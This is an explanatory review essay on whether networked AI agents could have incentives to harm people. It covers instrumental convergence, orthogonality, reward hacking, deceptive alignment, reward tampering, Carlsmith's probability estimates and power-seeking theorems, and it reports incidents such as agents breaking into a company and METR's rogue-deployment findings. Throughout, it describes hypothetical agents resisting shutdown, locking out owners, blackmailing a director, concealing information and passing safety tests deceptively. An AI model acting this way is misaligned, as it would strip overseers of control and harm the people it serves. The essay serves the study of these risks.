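# Could AI systems in computer networks have incentives to harm people? The arguments and evidence for catastrophic risk

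## The question and its terms

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence asks whether AI systems could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation, and how. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. For decades it concerned machines that nobody had built, but companies now run AI systems that execute code, hold passwords, send messages and deal with other AI systems. Could systems like these come to have reasons to harm people, and could the harm reach the scale of a civilisation?

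Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) gathered reactions to incidents over the summer, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, while other researchers found the idea far-fetched.

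"Catastrophe" here means mass death, a lasting collapse of society or a permanent loss of human control. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, defines it similarly, as globally devastating harm or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. The review notes that self-driving cars have already killed pedestrians, but such deaths, though tragic, are far from catastrophic in this sense. A takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot win back, would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

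### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the patterns in that writing. They then train it further to shape how it behaves.

On its own, the model can only answer. To make an agent, engineers add software, called scaffolding, that runs the model in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model produces a request to use one of them, say to open a file of invoices. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result as new text, and the model produces its next request. Memory, often just a store of notes that the model can reread, lets it continue a task over many rounds. Credentials are the passwords and digital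 keys that other computers accept as proof of permission. An agent with a key to the company's bank account can make a payment by producing a line of text.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. Definitions vary between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent commercial agents, counted a system as an agent only if it could do most of its work without continuous input, break a broad objective into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls by itself), change its surroundings rather than merely converse, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. A narrow system is software that does one kind of task, such as setting prices or trading shares. It can also act fast and do damage, but its designers fix in advance what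 it can do.

Words such as "goal" and "pursue" usually describe people, and they mislead if taken too literally. Staufer and colleagues use them as shorthand for computational processes. Bales and colleagues note that the case for catastrophic risk does not assume consciousness or humanlike desires. An agent has a goal, in this sense, if its actions reliably push towards some outcome and it changes its approach when something blocks the way. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal, such as gaining access, getting money or staying switched on, because it helps with something else.

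### What a network adds

Networked AI means AI systems that can act on other computers, services or AI systems through a network. The network most obviously extends an AI's reach. Bengio and colleagues say the extent of that reach depends on how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has to them and what it has permission to do there. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that administers cloud computers may run on the same model, but only the agent could set up new machines for copies of itself.

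Networked agents also act at machine speed. At the end of 2025, six of the thirty products in the index could start work in response to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and finish with no person involved. For four products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent.

Software is easy to copy, and Bales and colleagues argue that large numbers of cooperating systems could have power that none of them has alone. Copies also share flaws. Nearly all the agents in the index relied on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a flaw in one family could appear in many products at once.

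Finally, a network connects agents to one another. Twenty of the thirty products supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and six supported a standard for interaction between agents. Connected agents can divide up work, but an error in one agent's output can also pass into another's input, and the group can do badly even when each agent does well at its own task. Bengio and colleagues cite a case where agents mismanaged a shared resource for that last reason, though in early 2026 they still saw little evidence of such failures in deployed systems. Connection also gives people some control over agents, since a bank can revoke a key and a cloud provider can close an account.

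### Training by reward

Much of an agent's later training is reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely next time. The score may come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The designers don't program the system with a method for the task or with goals. A system that has received a lot of reward may end up pursuing reward itself, what the designers wanted, or something else that accompanied both during training.

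Training can go wrong in different ways. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them and never won the race. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was sound. Both are examples of misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended.

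### Three senses of "incentive"

Saying that an AI system has an "incentive" to do something can mean at least three different things. Suppose an agent is instructed to keep a company's costs down, and can read the accounts, pay and cancel suppliers, and send email.

Suppose the agent's developers trained it on simulated companies and rewarded it whenever the month's recorded spending fell. Paying invoices late lowers that figure, so training strengthened the habit of paying late. The agent has an incentive to delay payment in the sense that **training rewarded the behaviour**. It needs no plan, and it may keep paying late at a company where late fees push costs up. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave Gulf News a similar explanation of the OpenAI agents' conduct, saying that they communicated with each other because communicating earned reward.

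Now suppose that the agent does have low costs as a goal, whatever its training history. The finance director's password would help, since the agent could then cancel contracts without waiting for approval. The agent has an incentive to get the password in the sense that **the action serves the goal**, even if no training episode ever involved a password. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses "incentives" in this sense, for the secondary objectives that a goal and an environment together induce.

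*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test for one version of the idea. Its example is a system that picks posts to win clicks. Posts shift a reader's opinions, which affect what the reader clicks on. The test keeps the post fixed and changes only the opinions, to what they would have been after a different post. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system can affect its score through the reader's opinions, whether or not its designers wanted it to.

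The password, like money, computing power and continued operation, would help with many goals. Acting to gain or keep such things is called power-seeking. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals would all give an agent reason to seek power.

Other incentives arise only because **somebody else may respond**. Suppose the packaging supplier has an agent that will tie the company into a longer contract if it learns that a rival has offered a lower price. The cost-cutting agent then has a reason to hide the rival's offer and act before the supplier's agent does. Similarly, if the finance director plans to replace the cost-cutting agent next week with one that spends more freely, it has a reason to make its cuts hard to reverse before then.

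The distinction between these cases matters because their remedies differ. The developers can fix the late payments by correcting the reward. That may not solve the password problem, in which case the company would have to put the password out of the agent's reach unless it can change the agent's goal. Even with a respectable goal, the agent would have a reason to keep the offer secret for as long as the supplier is likely to react.

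Specialists also disagree about what "incentive" means. Earlier formal work identified incentives from the structure of the training setup and treated influence outside that structure as an accidental side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader, more cautious definition based on how the environment actually works, under which some of those side effects count as incentives.

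### Harm as aim, means and side effect

An agent can have a reason to do something harmful without having any reason to want the harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for whether an agent intended a result. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended a result if leaving the garage alone would have suited him just as well, had that result been certain either way. He intended the payment, because he would not have set the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The test also applies to intermediate steps. A robot that resists shutdown so that it can fetch coffee intends to resist, because it would skip that step if nothing threatened to stop it.

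The cost-cutting agent could do harm in each of these ways. Harm would be its aim if its final goal were to hurt the staff. Harm would be a means if the agent threatened to publish the finance director's private messages unless she left its cuts alone. Harm would be a side effect if the agent cancelled the fire alarm inspection to save the fee and people died in a fire as a result.

The main argument for catastrophic risk is that AI systems might harm people as a means to a goal or as a side effect of pursuing it. Bales and colleagues describe both: AI systems might disempower people to stop them from interfering, and might seize resources that people rely on. Neither requires malice, but a harm is not excused because it is a side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that the law counts extremely likely results of a deliberate act as intended, an idea that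 goes back to Jeremy Bentham's "oblique intent". Distinguishing means from side effects still helps predict what an agent will do. An agent that skips inspections to save money has no reason to refuse a safe option that costs the same, whereas an agent that needs a director out of the way has a reason to get around whatever protects her.

### Motive, means and scale

The worry breaks into three claims, and each can fail without the others.

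- **Motive:** a system would have a reason, in one of the three senses of "incentive", to cause harm.
- **Means:** it could act on that reason through networks. (The word has its detective-story sense here, of ability.)
- **Scale:** the harm could become a catastrophe.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides the problem in a similar way, but treats opportunity as a separate heading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. The finding therefore gives some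 support for motive and means, but none for scale in those models. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The question of motive includes how often a system acts in harmful ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes systems' capabilities from their propensities, meaning how often and why they use abilities that undermine human control. Frequency matters more as use grows, because a system that behaves badly in one run in a million would do so about a thousand times in a billion runs.

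People can argue about what an AI agent could do without settling whether it would have a motive to do it. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, told Gulf News that an agent could arrange to run on outside hardware, where its developer could not unplug it. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun replied that the leading models need massive data centres, and that very few places could host them. Their disagreement is about hardware and hardly touches on why an agent would try to move.

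For a single system that harms people for a reason of its own, the three claims combine as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(motive) × P(means, given motive) × P(scale, given motive and means)

If each factor were one half, the product would be one in eight. But the formula covers only that route to harm. Many narrow systems might together do great damage through behaviour that training had rewarded, without any plan to do so, and people might deliberately release a dangerous agent.

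No one kind of evidence settles all three claims.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Motive | Says what follows from certain goals, without showing that real systems have them |
| Mathematical models | Motive | Hold only under their assumptions |
| Scenarios | Means, scale | Can show that a path is coherent, but not how likely it is |
| Record of narrow systems | Motive (as rewarded behaviour), scale | Past damage stopped far short of catastrophe |
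| Laboratory experiments | Motive, means | Artificial settings |
| Incidents | Motive, means | Few cases, and the causes are often in dispute |
| Expert estimates | All three | Judgements about the other evidence, with little new evidence of their own |

Laboratory experiments are the hardest of these to weigh. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole ability in question, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. None scored high on the last point. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Better experiments would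 help, but the most realistic way to learn whether an agent would spread across the internet and resist removal is to let it try, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to what responsible research can show about the most dangerous abilities.

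## The argument that goals create reasons to harm people

The oldest argument that AI systems could have a motive to harm people is philosophical and doesn't depend on data about any particular system. It concerns what else an agent would have reason to do because it has some goal, often a harmless one. An agent has an "incentive" to do something, in this sense, if doing it serves the agent's goal. Critics usually dispute only one step of the argument, so it helps to consider each step separately.

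### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He thought that careful design could prevent these drives from causing harm.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot that chooses whatever actions will lead to the most good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Computing power helps with chess, so it has a reason to break into other machines and run copies of itself there. A faster algorithm would improve every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite its software. It also has a reason to guard its goal, since a future version with a different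 goal would not work towards this one. Nobody told the robot to hurt people, but nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

One part of the original argument is weaker than the rest. Omohundro expected systems that can improve themselves to end up as the rational agents of economic theory. Such an agent gives every outcome a number for its desirability, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

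Expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Omohundro's reason was that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and end up no better off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts most of Omohundro's reasoning but doubts that agents would remove every inconsistency, because an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect anyone to exploit them. Later versions of the argument do not need agents to be consistent, only to plan well enough to notice that access, money and continued operation would help them achieve their goals.

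### Would an intelligent system choose better goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on an island. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to outwit its owners would also see that endless chess is pointless.

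Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis does not depend on Hume. Bostrom borrows from Derek Parfit an imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and a system's power would come from its ability to plan. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the simpler example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess, which will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

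The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept that the thesis holds for skill at planning, but argue that threatening humanity would take more than that skill. It would take a richer intelligence that can reflect on its own goals. In their view, a system with that ability would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without such self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals occur together so often in people, it is hard to see why they would rarely do so in machines.

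The orthogonality thesis, even if true, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and developers will build just a few of them. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and certain goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but other arguments are needed to show that AI systems would be dangerous.

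### Useful, but would an agent pursue it?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supplies the next step. Some instrumental goals, he says, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five, which also appear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

- staying in existence;
- keeping its final goals unchanged;
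- becoming more intelligent and better informed;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns to save themselves trouble, without feeling any urge to do so.

An agent with a modest goal could still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them repeatedly and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action served its goal better. People could get in the way of such an agent, and they are made of matter that it could use. It might cooperate with them for years, then turn against them when cooperation was no longer the best way to achieve its goal.

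Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust its promises. An agent with good advisers may need little intelligence of its own. If an agent has rivals of similar power, it may find that expanding would take too many resources.

The exceptions point to a gap in the thesis, because an action can be useful for a goal without being the best way to pursue it. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. That risk reduces the number of games it plays by ten on average. If locking the owner out would take the time of two games and carry no other risk, the robot does better to lock the door. But if there were a 5% chance that the owner would respond by dismantling it, locking the door would mean about fifty fewer games on average, and the robot would do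 better to leave the door open, even though its goal is the same.

Bales and colleagues review similar doubts from several philosophers and AI researchers. Gallow examined the proposed instrumental goals separately and found that some are plausibly convergent and others are not. Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. Goertzel points out that safety depends on the goals that future systems actually have, which human intentions and training will constrain. An instrumental goal that helps with most possible goals could still be useless for the ones that developers produce. Bales and colleagues think this is a good reason to study likely goals more closely, but they apply the same objection to the critics, since Gallow's negative results assume that a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible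 desires. The formal versions of the thesis that Turner and others have tried to prove also depend on which goals they consider.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical prediction that could turn out false. Training might produce agents that never consider plans involving unauthorised power, much as most people never consider murder. But murder would not serve most people's aims anyway, whereas these agents would have to disregard every plan to gain such power while understanding that it would help them. He suspects that training agents to do this would be delicate.

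### Do only evolved creatures seek power?

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In a 2019 essay that Carlsmith discusses, LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that if people seek power, it is because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that AI systems will have a different history.

Carlsmith replies that this objection misses the instrumental argument, which isn't based on what people are like. It is based on the claim that power is useful for achieving goals, which is true even for a chess robot with no evolutionary history. The argument also doesn't imply that every agent will be visibly ambitious. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, since the effort rarely pays off, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How much power an agent seeks depends on how easily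 it can get it, and this may become easier as agents become more capable.

Carlsmith takes seriously a stronger version of LeCun's objection, which is that developers can try to build agents that don't seek power, whereas evolution had no such aim. If developers can reward agents for staying within their permissions, and the agents still do so in new situations, they may never act on their instrumental reasons, but philosophical argument can't settle whether this training works.

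### How a system could end up with the wrong goal

Carlsmith explains how an agent could end up with a goal that conflicts with what people want, even though its developer doesn't want this and no one acts with malice.

Designers can only reward what they can measure. A measure that tracks what they want under ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system tries hard to maximize it. The boat that circled for points is one case. In another, people rated a system's attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The same thing happens without computers. Railway builders paid by the mile, for example, have a reason to lay track that nobody needs. Engineers can usually see and fix such errors in weak systems. This is harder with more capable systems, because people value them for finding solutions that nobody thought of, and nobody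 can check in advance all the ways such a solution might go wrong. A capable system might also hide what it did from the people who rate it.

Even a perfect reward can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but not new situations, as the coin-collecting agent did. Suppose developers train a system to find its way out of mazes, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system could learn to look for either the exit or the arrow, and both would earn full reward. Only a maze with the arrow in the wrong place would reveal the difference. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and learned to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in a world without monsters.

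Training may favour the wrong goal because it is simpler or leads to reward sooner. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes. Most people do not have that goal, and until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. People pursue sex, status and safety instead, which used to result in passing on genes, but many people now use contraception.

A system could understand what people want and still be dangerous. If developers trained agents to get bananas in a complicated world full of people, the agents might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour. They might then behave well whenever that brought them bananas, while bananas remained their only final goal. Such an agent could pass its safety tests because passing was useful, then become dangerous once its developers deployed it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

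The shield collector did no harm beyond wasting effort. Carlsmith calls it an open empirical question how often such problems will arise. A wrong goal can also do harm without threatening everyone. He describes a system that manages an electricity grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should serve. People in the other town could suffer badly, but the damage stays local unless the system also resists correction or tries to acquire more computers. Goals limited to the next few minutes would give a system less reason to gather power, though companies will want agents to run factories and manage research over years.

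### An agent that guards its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts with an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send it a large reward to show that something in the world has gone well, and it has to work out what pleased them. One possibility is that the reward signal itself is what matters, and no observation can refute that.

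Cohen and Hutter gave an example in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, whose reward is whatever number the camera records. So far, the two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. It then gets a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which gives it a reason to control what the camera records from then on.

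The agent could endanger people by trying to keep the 1 in view. An asteroid might destroy the camera, or a person might take the paper away. Like the agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, this agent could always reduce its remaining risk a little further, in this case by using more energy, so it would end up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth. A sufficiently advanced agent would win that competition, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

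The argument rests on six assumptions. Each could fail, and some of the failures are things that designers could aim for.

| Assumption about the agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about how its world works at least as well as a person does | It has learned to do its task well without ever modelling where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result | Its designers keep it close to imitating people, or make it very averse to risk |
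| It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the signal itself is the goal | It has only ever met a small artificial world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test the two ideas cheaply | It plans over so short a period that a test costs too much, or it has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Its designers have sealed it off so well that it has no route to its reward |
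| It would beat weaker agents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win | It is not capable enough |

The most basic objection is to the first assumption. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment, argue that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Similarly, a monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation but refuse it because it would interfere with his other aims.

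Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. It can do well only by treating reward as evidence of what counts as success and then acting to get more reward. It could then use that strategy elsewhere. This is a good answer for agents that learn new tasks from reward as they go, but it is much weaker for an agent that receives no reward once it is in use. Pope has suggested, though, that an AI would probably still take the dangerous step of trying to control the source of its reward, but would do so to stop further training from changing its goals.

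### Rogue AI by design or by accident

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio argues that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, he argues, because it could copy itself onto many other computers and pool what all the copies learned. He concludes that somebody could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own goals. He thinks such a system would be potentially rogue, meaning that it could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, unless its goals reliably ruled out such harm.

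That is a claim about what could happen, and Bengio concedes that it does not show that anyone will build such a system. The simplest way it might happen is that someone who wants to kill a great many people gets the recipe and builds one on purpose. LeCun's objection does not apply to this case, because the system would be doing what its builder asked, with no need for a misgeneralised goal or instrumental convergence. The risk depends on how many people could get the recipe and the hardware, and whether others could stop them.

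A rogue system could also come about by accident. Someone might ask an AI to fix the climate without specifying what counts as harm, and the AI might design a virus to reduce the human population. Bengio compares such systems to corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from corporations but gives them a simpler instruction, to maximise profit within the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law. Corporations need people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse or talk to the press. An AI system that could act without people would lack that check. Armies and companies may build such systems anyway if more autonomy gives them an advantage over their rivals.

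Bengio nearly agrees with LeCun about survival instincts. Evolution had to give animals a strong survival instinct, but he says designers should avoid giving one to AI. The two disagree about whether leaving out the instinct would be enough, since an agent without it may still have to keep running to reach almost any goal.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith split the argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, so that readers can see exactly where they disagree. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans.

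| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of them do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
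| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A long list of premises can lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, but a shorter version with three premises also gave him about 5%. He warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with already shared his concern. The estimate leaves out deliberate misuse and disasters that kill huge numbers of people without ending human control.

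The first premise is largely a forecast about technology. Someone who was certain of it but kept Carlsmith's other numbers would get an overall estimate of about 8%, or about 10% if they were also certain of the second premise. Eric Drexler disputes the second premise, arguing that advanced AI need not have goals of its own. A company could use one system to propose plans, another to predict their profits and a third to judge whether they are legal. Carlsmith agrees that this might work and says he would be much reassured if systems with goals turned out to have no special advantage, but he adds that the parts could together behave like a single planner. The agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed show that companies already want software that plans and acts, but they don't show that such software needs the strategic understanding in Carlsmith's definition.

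Most objections to the argument about motive concern the third premise. The premise is false if developers can train agents not to seek power, or to have goals that power would not serve. Carlsmith gave it a 40% chance of being true. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless systems actively deceived their developers, and he was unsure how common such deception would be. Lowering his estimate for this premise to 10% would cut the final probability to a little over 1%, and raising it to 80% would double the final probability to about 10%.

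The fourth and fifth premises depend on how people respond. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give warning, and he thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to act on it. He also expected the less careful ones to use risky systems anyway and pressure the rest to keep up. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less severe than the permanent defeat of humanity. He thought the situation would look dire after a trillion dollars of damage, but that people might still recover control.

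## Mathematical models of AI incentives

Whether the chess robot should lock its owner out depended on how the owner would respond. With a mathematical model, researchers can specify such details in advance and work out what an agent would then have reason to do, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

### Counting goals

Bostrom claimed that a wide range of goals would give an agent reason to seek things like resources and survival. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) checked this by counting how many goals do so for agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its action determines the next state, or the odds of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal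 policy earns as much reward as any policy can. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent looks only one step ahead, and near 1 it cares about the distant future almost as much as the next step.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can go on to any one of three rooms and stay there. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so all that matters is where it ends up. Nobody knows its rewards, so treat them as independent and identically distributed, meaning that the reward for each of the four end states is a separate draw from the same distribution. If there are no ties, each end state has a one in four chance of being the best, and the robot should go right whenever the best one is a room:

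P(going right is optimal) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4

Shutting down would be optimal only if it were better than every alternative, which becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows. With 99 rooms on the right, going right would be optimal 99 times in 100, even though the robot doesn't value survival in itself.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

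Power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

γ is the discount rate, and V(s) is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent is very far-sighted, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction that leads to the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

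The theorems don't require rewards to be independent. They apply to any set of rewards and cover every way of arranging those rewards among the states. If the four end states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. Shutdown is worth 4 in six of them, and going right is best in the other 18. More generally, if the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, the larger side is best in at least as many arrangements as the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game. Most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

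However, the route with more power isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, one route has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the more powerful route is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest. The robot's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it looks only one step ahead, it is equally likely to go left or right at the fork, because it compares just one randomly drawn reward on each side.

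### From the theorem to trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to their proofs, because learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. They conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they had no formal account of when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed the optimality requirement. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that a decision procedure tends to seek power if it is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. This covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, including one that settles for a good enough result.

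Turner has since criticised the original paper for assuming that reward becomes a system's goal, which he argues need not happen. He also thinks the focus on optimal policies is misleading for alignment work, though he thinks the later theorems have a chance of applying to realistic systems. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce each possible goal, so the three-in-four figure can't be used as a forecast about a trained agent.

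In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that even randomly chosen goals would have the consequences that Bostrom expected. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. How much Sia would lose by pursuing power also depends on what else it wants. An agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources.

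Gallow does find three biases, though. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and keep later choices open. The last two biases arise for much the same reason as at the fork. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then pick either of two prizes, or change its desires in a way that would make it pick the first prize. If the values of these three outcomes are independent and identically distributed, there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is one in which Sia keeps its desires.

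A bias towards having choices is different from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia will probably play, because only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many plans play at least once. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give Sia more choices, since other agents often force it to make decisions. Even if a bias exists, it can be very small. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

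### Would most goals lead to disaster?

The argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't come close to showing this. He says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps answer the objection that people could switch off an agent that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that agents would try to take over. A robot that disables its off switch so that it can reach a room has done something dangerous, but it might not seek any more power than it needs to get there.

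Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a separate state. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If there are 97 such states on the left of the fork and still three rooms on the right, the same arithmetic makes going left optimal 97 times in 100. Either this trick would work on real agents, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the 97 states are much the same and value them alike. In the second case, the states' rewards aren't independent. Assuming i.i.d. rewards simplifies the calculation by ignoring such similarities, so counting states reveals little about what the agent will do.

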